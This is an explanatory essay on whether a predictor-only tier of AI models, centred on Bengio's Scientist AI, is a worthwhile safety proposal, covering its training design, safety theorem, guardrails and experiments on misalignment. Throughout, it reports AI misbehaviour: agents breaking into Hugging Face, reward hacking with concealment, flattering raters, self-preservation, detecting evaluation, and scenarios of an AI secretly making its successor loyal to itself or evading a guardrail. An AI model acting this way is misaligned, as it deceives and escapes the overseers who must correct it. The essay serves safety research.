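# Is a predictor-only model tier a worthwhile safety ask?

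## What is being asked for, and by whom

A predictor-only model tier is a proposed class of strong AI models that developers would train to predict and never to pursue goals. Governments, companies and researchers would use these models for forecasting, research and high-stakes advice, and ordinary systems for other work. The proposal comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. It runs against the direction of the industry, whose leading companies increasingly build agents. These systems choose their outputs for the results they bring about, usually over many steps and with tools such as a web browser. The Times of Israel's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Advocates of the tier want models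 without goals to handle the most consequential questions.

### How developers make a current model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1.61 if that probability was 20% and 0.69 if it was 50%. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure slightly changes the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text and has absorbed a great deal about the world in order to do so. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, is the best-known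 advocate of non-agentic AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he writes that the knowledge gained at this stage exceeds that of any individual human.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. In its mildest form, staff or contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. This teaches it to respond like a helpful assistant without using any reward.

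In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring process gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the scores come from human ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters are slow, so developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and let it do much of the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known one or a program passes its tests. Models trained this way learn to write out a private chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers also apply RL to tool use, giving the model a task and some software to work with and rewarding it if the task gets done.

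In practice, developers interleave imitation, preference training and RLVR, according to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, a Substack essay published in August 2026. Even a snapshot taken before any RL has probably been influenced by RL indirectly, by learning to imitate reasoning written by an older, RL-trained model.

For this tier, a predictor is a model trained only to estimate what is likely to be true or to come next, with no reward for what its answers cause. A base model qualifies because, during pretraining, the next word of a news article stays the same whatever the model predicts. RL, by contrast, rewards an answer for its effect, such as pleasing a rater or finishing a task. Scientist AI, the design Bengio is developing at his nonprofit, LawZero, would also qualify. It would give probabilities for statements about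 the world, whereas a base model gives them for the next word.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out Scientist AI, treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how far it is directed at goals, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI is meant to have the intelligence without the goals or the affordances.

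### One question put to different systems

Suppose the managers of a pension fund want to know whether a certain bank will fail within a year.

A base model that receives only the words "Will this bank fail within a year?" will continue them as some document might, perhaps with a second question or the opening of a newspaper column. To get a forecast, the fund's analysts have to write a text that a forecast would naturally follow, such as a summary of the bank's accounts ending in "probability of failure within twelve months:". They can then read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible numbers. These probabilities estimate how such a document would continue, and they depend a good deal on how the analysts framed it.

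A chat model, meaning one trained by imitation and RLHF, answers straight away when asked whether a bank will fail. It will probably discuss capital ratios and uninsured deposits, add a caution about financial advice and give a view. This makes it far easier to use than a predictor-only model. But training has pushed it towards answers that raters liked, and a rater judging such an answer does not know whether the bank will fail.

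To answer the question, an agent looks up the bank's filings, reads the news, runs a stress test in a spreadsheet and writes a memo. With the right permissions, it could also move the fund's deposits elsewhere. Its research may well produce a better forecast than the chat model's, and that forecast comes from a system that was rewarded in training for results.

A predictor can also get help with research from a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, feeds it information and may carry out its suggestions. A modest scaffold would fetch the bank's latest accounts, ask the predictor fifty smaller questions about depositors and loan losses, and combine the answers. A more ambitious one would ask how likely each of a hundred possible trades is to protect the fund, then place the best one. The model is the same in both cases, but the model and the trading scaffold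 together form an agent.

### Tools and oracles

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He suggested thinking of it as a "tool" like Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. In the same year Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a study of "oracles", AI systems confined to answering questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this work and its central difficulty, which is that people act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle with its own aims could pursue them through its readers. In an April 2026 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice,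 Bengio argued that earlier writers had expected to train oracles by RL to make good predictions. He said such a system could benefit from misleading people now if that made the world easier to predict later, whereas his own design fits only past data. His approach is closer to the earlier work than this suggests. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke worked on the same difficulty in 2017, and the Scientist AI paper uses a version of their remedy, which is to ask for a forecast on the assumption that the answer will have no influence.

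### Three versions of the ask

The full request is for a class of predictors near the frontier (the most capable models at a given time), reserved for forecasting, research and high-stakes advice. It combines requests from several sources, including Bengio and LawZero. None of them has made the full request in those words, but they ask for parts of it, which would cost from very little to billions of dollars.

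In the least demanding version, laboratories would keep a snapshot of each model from before heavy reinforcement learning and let researchers use it. The Substack essay proposes roughly this. Its author supposes that companies already keep intermediate copies, if only to resume interrupted training runs, so the new request is to keep copies from before and after each major kind of training.

The request is also conditional. Researchers would first compare the base, chat and reasoning versions of open-weight models, using forecasting questions with known outcomes and expert judgments of philosophical work. If the earlier versions did better, laboratories should train that branch well and open it to safety researchers. The argument rests on the worry that RLVR damages open-ended thinking, not on concern about hidden goals. Advocates of the tier could adopt the request, but they would be relying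 on a safety argument that the essay does not make.

Storing a copy of the model from before safety training is cheap, but securing it may not be, since it could comply with requests that the finished product refuses. The essay warns about this risk. The cost would also rise if the comparison leads to a separately trained model for conceptual work, as the author thinks it might.

**A purpose-built predictor.** In this version, funders or governments pay for a frontier-scale model designed from the start as a predictor. Bengio and LawZero come nearest to asking for it. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, and wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that it aims to build an AI that is completely non-agentic, keeps no memory between questions and returns probabilities for statements. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that LawZero had raised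 about $35 million from philanthropists by May 2026, and puts the cost of a true frontier-scale model in the billions.

Governments have since granted part of the request. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (about US$216 million) from Canada and Germany, which will help pay for more researchers and for dedicated computing in Canada. This is about six times what the organisation had raised by the spring, but still a small part of the full cost. In October, Bengio (2026) wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* of a plan to secure "billions more".

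How much computing the project needs depends on what the predictor is for. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail, which estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high, needs less computing than a frontier model because its task is narrower. But he agreed that a guardrail as capable as the agent it watches would roughly double the computing needed, so the lower estimate applies to a weaker guardrail, in which he warned an agent may find loopholes. Retraining an existing model towards the Scientist AI objective would take less computing than training a new one, but it would give up the mathematical guarantees he hopes to offer, which require training from scratch.

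Bengio's plan also differs from the tier in what happens after the predictor is built. LawZero plans to use it first as a guardrail and then to build agents on the same foundation, which Bengio expects to have the same kind of safety guarantees. A funder of Scientist AI is therefore not paying for a model that will stay reserved for advice. Bengio's most immediate request to the companies is that they stop using untrusted AI systems to design the next generation, not that they build a predictor. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reports that he wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI altogether.

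The third version is a **mandate**, with rules requiring non-agentic models for named high-stakes uses. *Beyond AGI*, the United Nations University's summary of the 2025 Scientist AI paper, states this version most clearly. It lists among the paper's recommendations that governments should mandate non-agentic designs in fields such as healthcare and finance.

The paper's own language is much softer. In the abstract and conclusion, Bengio and colleagues hope that policymakers, researchers and developers will favour the safer path. They also call for legal and regulatory measures, but these are aimed at misuse of Scientist AI. Their discussion of medicine doesn't fit well with a ban on agents in that field, since they count medical diagnosis among the narrow uses in which systems are often agentic and propose a guardrail to check such systems' actions. Bengio came closer to a mandate in the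 April interview, when he sketched a treaty under which countries would agree to develop advanced AI safely, "maybe using techniques like Scientist AI" or anything else with strong assurances behind it. Several designs could meet that standard, so the narrower demand is better credited to the university's summary than to Bengio.

A mandate would cost governments little money, but hospitals and banks would have to give up some tools, and regulators would need a workable test of what counts as non-agentic. If agency comes in degrees, as the 2025 paper says, someone has to decide how much to allow, and whether to measure it in the model alone or in the model together with its scaffold.

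### What would make the ask worthwhile

Advocates have limited time and limited influence with laboratories and governments, so they have to choose which asks to make. Whether an ask is worth making depends on how much risk it would remove if granted, how likely anyone is to grant it, what resources it would require, and what side effects it would have.

The expected value of a request is the amount of risk it would remove multiplied by its chance of success. A request that would remove a tenth of the total risk, with a 1% chance of success, is worth as much as one that would remove a five-hundredth with a 50% chance. Advocates should also count only the difference their own effort makes. Canada and Germany have already promised money, so the case for more campaigning on a purpose-built predictor depends on what additional money, or support from another government, would add.

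A laboratory that opens a snapshot uses staff time and takes on a security risk. A government that funds a predictor spends money it could have put into other safety work, and advocates give this request attention that might have been more useful for another. A strong predictor might help researchers make agents safer, but it might equally help them make agents more capable.

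## The case for advice from a model with no stake in the outcome

A hidden goal does more damage in forecasting than in coding because forecasts are harder to check. If a coding agent cheats on a task, a programmer can run the program, see it fail and discard it. The pension fund's managers, who want to know whether a bank will fail, must decide what to do with the deposits now. Even a year later, they will learn very little from a single outcome about whether 10% was the right forecast. An adviser that preferred one outcome could shade its answers by a few percentage points each time without anyone noticing. Supporters of the tier therefore want forecasts and high-stakes advice to come from a system never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers.

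In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry about implicit agency in current models, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to see in the system's answers. Bengio traces it to both stages of training. People wrote the pretraining text in pursuit of their own goals, so a model that imitates it also learns patterns of goal-seeking, including self-preservation. During reinforcement learning, a model can win approval by flattering raters or hiding things from them. Staying in operation also helps with almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goals may protect itself even though nobody asked it to.

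A predictor can still be wrong, and its errors may follow the biases of its data, but supporters argue that it would have no reason to slant its answers to get people to do something. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives examples of questions it might answer, such as whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that such a model could estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring about the principle.

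### How Scientist AI would produce an answer

To build Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues want to start by converting all the training data into true statements, each marked as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. If a newspaper writes that the bank is sound, the data records that the newspaper wrote this on 3 March, which is true whether or not the bank is sound. The bank's soundness becomes a latent variable, something nobody has observed directly and the model has to infer.

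Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an internet full of pages claiming the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim. A model trained on the sorted version of those pages would learn a good deal about the people who make the claim without having to treat it as true.

The predictor's answers should then approximate the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability that results from taking an initial estimate, called the prior, and updating it on the data. Suppose that 10% of banks like this one are insolvent, and that 60% of insolvent banks file their accounts late, compared with 10% of sound ones. If this bank files late, the probability that it is insolvent becomes

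(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.40.

Scientist AI would apply the same rule to whole causal models of the world, with a prior that favours models with short descriptions. No computer could do this exactly, so developers would train a neural network to approximate the result, using a loss that reaches zero only when the network matches the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior and the data, and not on any effects the answers might have. An honest answer can still be wrong when the data are thin or the prior is poor.

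They worry most about confident mistakes, such as the predictor giving more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They expect these mistakes to occur on a shrinking share of questions, given enough training. But their proof assumes that the predictor converges on the posterior, which is the harder part to show.

A network's immediate answer may be poor when a question needs several steps of reasoning. A second model, the Explainer, therefore proposes relevant statements, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. For the bank, the Explainer might propose that large depositors will withdraw their money this spring. The predictor might estimate a 30% chance of these withdrawals, a 50% chance that the bank fails if they happen, and a 2% chance that it fails if they don't. The combined forecast of failure would then be 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 16.4%. The full system would average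 over several sets of such statements, and the fund's analysts could read them to see where they disagreed.

Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer must also propose that the claim is true. This trains the predictor to judge truth as well as to model what people say. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral predictor evaluates them.

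The model's neutrality is supposed to come from consequence invariance, the requirement that nothing in training depends on the effects of the model's own answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and some practices that look harmless. For example, developers could not release two versions of the predictor, wait six months and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, because it might have done better by influencing events. They would have to choose between versions using the fixed dataset. Whatever happened after release could go into the next model's dataset as ordinary records.

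LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazil footballer who has to forecast the team's result. The player can make sure the forecast is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Training that never rewards outcomes gives a predictor no incentive to learn this trick. The predictor can still forecast how people will react to its answers if asked, and its forecasts may still change events by accident.

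Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past alone and preserve every prior probability, so that only equally likely futures are swapped. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same. In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and a published forecast of a rise makes a rise more likely. Swapping up and down preserves the prior probabilities. A predictor that respects this symmetry and leans towards a rise at −5 must lean equally towards a fall at +5, so it cannot keep pushing the number up to +10. It could still push the number back to zero, since zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that outsiders would find the property hard to test.

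The last component is the guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the effects of releasing an answer before the user sees it. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain recipe will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold then uses the predictor to estimate how likely releasing this figure is to lead to one of the harms on the designers' list, compared with releasing nothing. The estimate is 30%, far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user receives only "noprediction".

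The formal version compares log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. If that chance were 1% without the answer and 30% with it, releasing the answer would multiply the odds by about 42 and raise the log-odds by 3.7. The scaffold withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

This comparison treats silence as the cautious choice, which is often wrong for high-stakes advice. A doctor who gets no answer still has to treat the patient. Bengio and colleagues accept that settings where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis, but they don't provide one.

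### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so if the predictor understated harm, the guardrail would let its dangerous answers through. Fornasiere and colleagues see little risk at the start or end of training, because neither a randomly initialised network nor the posterior it is trained towards has coherent goals. The difficulty is keeping the network from picking up goals in between.

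Bengio and colleagues address this with their Theorem 5.26. Designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on how much the system may add to its log-odds. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would exceed that limit compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that at every step of training,

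probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, at the level of loss where that fraction is highest. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction, again among predictors with about the same loss. If at most one in a billion randomly initialised predictors is dangerous at any level of loss, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a million. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

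Predictors that permit a catastrophe may be rare among those with the same loss, as a small counting example shows. Suppose a predictor answers 100 questions about whether an action is safe, and a catastrophe requires it to give false reassurance on ten particular questions. Predictors that get exactly ten questions wrong all have the same loss. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten questions out of 100, and only one of them permits the catastrophe. If errors fall at random, R is about one in 17 trillion at this level of loss. Training reduces the number of errors, but there is no reason to expect it to favour this set of ten over any other, since it never rewards the consequences of errors.

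The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful turns with each of them, or 10,000 false answers in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

The full safety argument makes several assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss when training begins, and training does not make them much more common.
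- No part of training rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data in order to steer events through the predictor's answers.
- The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use, even though many individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful.

The argument for accuracy also requires that the data be informative, that at least one causal model the system can express be correct, and that a statement in factual form mean the same thing to the predictor as it does to the user.

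Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the predictor and the guardrail will both miss it. The theorem will not count the predictor as dangerous in that case, because it measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. The researchers also leave out agents built on top of a predictor and interactions among several predictors.

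The risk of misuse limits which questions a public version of the tier could answer. Fornasiere and colleagues think a safe public version is feasible if users can ask only factual questions and none about how agents would behave. These limits would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Applied strictly, the ban on questions about behaviour would also block questions about whether a government will invade its neighbour or whether depositors will panic. Officials would need a less restricted version, and preventing its misuse would depend on controlling who had access to it.

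### Whether rarity survives training

The tiny fractions in both counting examples come from treating errors as separate events. Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that their 1% is only illustrative. But neural networks often make many errors for a single reason. A guardrail that has failed to learn how people become dependent on chatbots could misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of equally accurate predictors had this gap, the dangerous fraction would be about 1%, not 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues allow for something similar in an appendix, noting that dangerous predictors can be far less rare if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely with little change in its loss.

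R would also be hard to measure. The comparison group for a well-trained predictor is random networks that predict equally well, but a random network almost never does, so researchers can't draw a sample and count the dangerous ones. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors within narrow ranges of loss. Finding many would show that R is large, but R might not be small even if the search found none.

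The limit on C is also an assumption. C is expected to be small because training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so any increase would be accidental. But an accidental increase could still be large, because training often finds simple, regular patterns first. Ten false answers that follow from one bad rule, such as "questions about chemistry are harmless", form a simpler pattern than ten scattered mistakes. If training made the fatal set in the first counting example a trillion times more common, the bound would rise from one in 17 trillion to about 6%.

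Bengio and colleagues propose a way to look for this. Researchers would take predictors with similar loss, choose a harmless property to stand in for danger, and check whether its presence is linked to anything the training procedure responds to, such as gradient size. A strong link would suggest that C is large. The paper also has a fallback argument that needs neither C nor R. If the predictor gets arbitrarily close to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the predictor is safe in the limit. No actual training run reaches that limit, which is why the main theorem covers predictors that stop short of it.

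LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) tells the public that, under clearly stated conditions, the chance of producing a dangerous system is extremely small. Those conditions require C and R to be small, but nobody has measured either, so the theorem does not yet yield a probability that a government could rely on. It better supports a comparison between training methods. Reinforcement learning on outcomes creates a direct pressure towards systems that steer events, and consequence-invariant training removes that pressure. Other things being equal, the second method should produce fewer systems with hidden goals, though nobody can say how many fewer.

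### Whether anyone can sort the text

Bengio and colleagues set out what sorting the text must achieve but give no method. A frontier-sized dataset is too large for people to sort by hand, so developers would need a model to do it, probably an existing language model with some of the faults that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. The sorting model would have to deal with sarcasm, fiction, anonymous posts and articles that quote one person quoting another.

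Treating doubtful cases as claims limits the damage from sorting errors. When the sorter labels a real measurement as a claim, the predictor loses a little information, but when it labels a false claim as a fact, the predictor must treat that claim as true. Drawing the boundary still takes judgement, and two careful teams could turn the same text into different datasets. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, while the paper treats published scientific theories as claims for the predictor to weigh and lets designers make exceptions.

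Cautious sorting is a particular drawback for an advice tier. Mathematics and the natural sciences supply plenty of proofs and measurements, but most writing about wars, elections and banks consists of claims, so the predictor would get less direct practice at judging facts in the fields where governments want forecasts. Bengio and colleagues expect the latent variables to make up for this. One fact about a bank can explain reports in many newspapers, so a model that infers the fact can account for the reports more simply than one that treats each separately.

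But "well-informed people believe the bank is sound" explains the reports almost as well. A predictor that learned this meaning would be right whenever informed people were right and wrong when they shared a mistake, which is when the fund most needs independent advice. This is a version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or making a model's answers reflect what it has worked out internally. The researchers who proposed the predictor design argue that a second, hidden meaning would explain the whole body of evidence less simply than the plain one, but they say their design solves the problem only in part.

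Researchers can test this step more easily than the safety bound. Bengio and colleagues propose asking a model about the same claim in factual form and in "someone claimed X" form, then checking that the factual answers stay the same when the claim is paraphrased or translated and don't contradict one another. The most informative test would use claims that most experts got wrong and a model whose training data ended before they discovered the error. If the model's answers in factual form just matched expert opinion, the sorting would have achieved very little.

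### What LawZero had built by late 2026

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no trained Scientist AI predictor and no test results for one, although the organisation may have results it has not published. The experiments on the page used existing open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish dropout, a disturbance that developers use in training, from a kind of noise that developers sometimes add when a model is in use. The study is relevant to whether a model could recognise that it is in training, but it does not test the Scientist AI design.

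LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing to train and evaluate the design's core components at scale. Bengio told CBS News in November that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because dangerous systems were arriving sooner than he had expected. It now wants to demonstrate a way of training that doesn't almost inevitably lead to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn its reward and tries to hide the cheating. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

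Bengio and colleagues suggest a quicker experiment, in which researchers could further train an existing language model on sorted data with the new objective and see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. The safety argument would not cover a retrained model, but the experiment would provide the first direct evidence that the method helps if the results were good, and would save a great deal of money if they were poor.

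### The cheaper argument against open-ended reinforcement learning

Base models already exist, and the case for them is simpler. Some people concerned with AI safety made it at the end of 2024, just after OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model. They hoped developers would keep to language modelling, perhaps with light RLHF to make the models helpful, and use scaffolds to extend what the models could do. They objected to open-ended reinforcement learning, by which they meant rewarding a model for solving hard problems to make it more capable.

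Part of the argument is that reinforcement learning encourages planning, because a reward at the end of a long answer strengthens the earlier tokens that led to it, whereas pretraining scores each token separately. Rewarding correct solutions also favours any method that works, including methods that people would not think of or understand, while imitating human writing puts little pressure on a model to exceed human ability.

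The last part of the case is that people can oversee the work by reading the text that software passes from one call of a simple model to the next. Each call is still opaque, but it does only a small piece of the work. A model trained by reinforcement learning may also write out its reasoning, but training rewards it for the result, so it may learn to write steps that look logical but carry information a human reader would miss.

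Critics replied that a fair comparison should hold ability constant. Suppose a large language model can solve an arithmetic problem in a single step, and a smaller one solves it equally well by writing out a method it learned through reinforcement learning. People can then inspect more of the smaller model's work, provided what it writes reflects what it computes. The critics thought that ensuring this was a manageable research problem. Defenders of simple models answered that the first priority was to stay below a dangerous level of ability, and that slower progress was an advantage.

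That answer suits a campaign to slow AI down better than a campaign for good advice. A pension fund or a health ministry is worse off with a weaker forecaster, so advocates of the tier can't treat weakness as only a benefit. They need evidence that simple models forecast well enough to be useful.

Developers did not follow the advice. The remaining part of the 2024 argument is a safety reason to keep snapshots from before heavy reinforcement learning and build advice systems around them.

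However, the two arguments do not fit together well, because the argument for using a base model assumes that human writing is fairly safe to imitate, whereas Bengio counts imitation among the sources of hidden goals. If he is right, an adviser built on a base model would avoid the pressures that reinforcement learning adds but still keep whatever goals it had learned to imitate.

### Trying more than one approach

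Companies could instead try to fix the agents they already sell, by training away bad behaviour and monitoring for what is left. Bengio doubts this will be enough, and he explained why to CBS News with an analogy. If drivers earn a reward for arriving early and the authorities put speed detectors along the road, the drivers will learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and clever ones may hack them. He would rather change how the drivers learn to drive. Some evidence supports the analogy: Bengio and colleagues cite findings that current models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

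Patching may still succeed, but the case for a predictor requires only a reasonable chance that it will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that patching has a 70% chance of making AI advice trustworthy, and that a predictor would succeed in 20% of the cases where patching fails. Pursuing both raises the chance of success from 70% to 76%. The gain shrinks if the two approaches tend to fail together, for example because both rely on tests that miss the same faults. It disappears if the predictor draws away so many researchers that patching's chance of success falls to 62%.

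A predictor will be of little use as insurance if it arrives after governments have come to depend on agents for advice. This favours base models and small experiments in the near term, even for people who think Scientist AI has the better safety argument.

The independence of the second approach also depends on how it is used. LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail, will monitor agents that other companies have trained in the usual way. In Bengio's analogy, it is a better speed detector, and if the agents learn to get around it, the predictor fails along with the other patches. A predictor that gives advice directly doesn't have to control an agent, and its forecasts could be sound even if every agent on the market were untrustworthy. The advice tier is therefore better insurance than the guardrail against the failure of patching, though it protects only the decisions people bring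 to it.

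## The objection that predictors imitate agents and can be built into them

The tier is good insurance only if its models have no goals of their own and stay out of systems that do, and critics doubt both. A base model imitates people who had goals, so it can continue a text as such a person would. Even a predictor that never did this could become the core of an agent if a scaffold acted on its answers. Experiments can settle much of the first dispute. The second is mostly about how much to worry, because it is already known that predictors can be built into agents.

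### Characters in the text

In September 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay *Simulators*. Safety researchers had spent the previous decade arguing over which of several imagined designs, such as agents and oracles, would be safest. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, janus argued that language models are none of these.

Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both falling rocks and burglars but don't have a burglar's goals. A language model is likewise a rule for turning the text so far into the text that comes next. The rule can generate a character who wants something, a character who wants the opposite, or a table of rainfall figures. Janus called the rule a simulator and the things it generates simulacra.

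On this view, a base model as a whole has no goals, but the character it is writing may have them. Suppose the pension fund's analysts ask for their forecast by typing the top of a stockbroker's research note. Brokers who want a bank's business have reason to write optimistically about the bank, and a model trained on many such notes will do the same. The fund then gets the same slanted forecast that the broker would have given it, even though the model has no goal of winning the bank's business. The harm could be greater inside a scaffold that carries out the model's suggestions, where a model writing as a reckless trader would make reckless trades.

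In 2023 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors turned this picture into a plan for using such models safely, in a paper called *Conditioning Predictive Models*. The user describes a situation in which the wanted document would exist, and the model predicts the document. The danger they stressed is that the likeliest author of a superb document may be an AI. Suppose AI systems write 20% of policy reports, and that one in 100 of their reports reaches some exceptional standard, compared with one in 10,000 of those written by people. Given a report of that standard, the probability that an AI wrote it is

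(0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.0001) = 0.96.

The model will then write what it expects such an AI to write, including anything that AI would slip into its advice. Hubinger and his co-authors recommended asking for work that capable people could have produced and describing circumstances in which an advanced AI was unlikely to be the author. This limits what an advice tier can safely get from a base model of any size. The further a request goes beyond the best human work, the harder it is to tell who the model is imitating.

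### Tests of base models

There is decent evidence that base models imitate people, including their flaws. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models match human behaviour better than their post-trained versions do. In the Qwen family of open-weight models, the base models became more human-like with each generation. The average gap in human-likeness between them and the instruction-tuned versions grew from an effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, where 0.2 usually counts as small. The paper suggests that this happens because human decisions rest on heuristics and biases, which base models pick up and reasoning training then overwrites with correct answers. A model that reasons as depositors do may therefore predict a bank run well but judge poorly whether the depositors are right to withdraw their money.

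The imitation extends to harmful behaviour. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) investigates why. The researchers took a base model, an aligned version and a version that had been narrowly trained on bad examples, and measured the probability each gave to the same harmful reply. The base model and the narrowly trained one gave it similar probabilities, well above the aligned model's. When the models continued the phrase "I wish I could", the same two spread their predictions over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase". The researchers interpret these results as a sign that narrow training had moved the model back towards the base model's behaviour. The results are weak evidence that base models are misaligned, because people do write harmful replies and an accurate predictor ought to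 give them a fair probability.

Reinforcement learning can also bring out a character that was already in the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong answers in several subject areas. Its behaviour became more misaligned during training, and the effect was stronger in a version that had never had safety training. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example of bad behaviour, so it could hardly have taught the model a villainous character from scratch. The paper links the change to persona features, patterns inside the model that correspond to kinds of character. If that is right, Bengio's two sources of hidden goals work together, because pretraining supplies the characters and reinforcement learning strengthens some of them.

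*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what pretraining contributes. The researchers compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer or better documents. They left this text unchanged for one model. For another, they removed documents about AI or about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the main body of text. For the other two, they added invented documents to the unfiltered text, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high.

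The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The bad option always offered something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The researchers drew 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and wrote the invented documents to match them. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no documents for them, to see whether the effect would extend to scenarios without matching documents.

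| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, because the researchers presented every pair of options in both orders. The ordinary model's 45% therefore shows an assistant character with hardly any leaning either way, and is not evidence of a schemer. Extra stories about bad AI changed the score by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones, whereas stories about good AI changed it much more.

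Adding the good stories in only the last tenth of base training gave most of the remedy's benefit, and the method lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. The effect persisted after further training by imitation and on preferences. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

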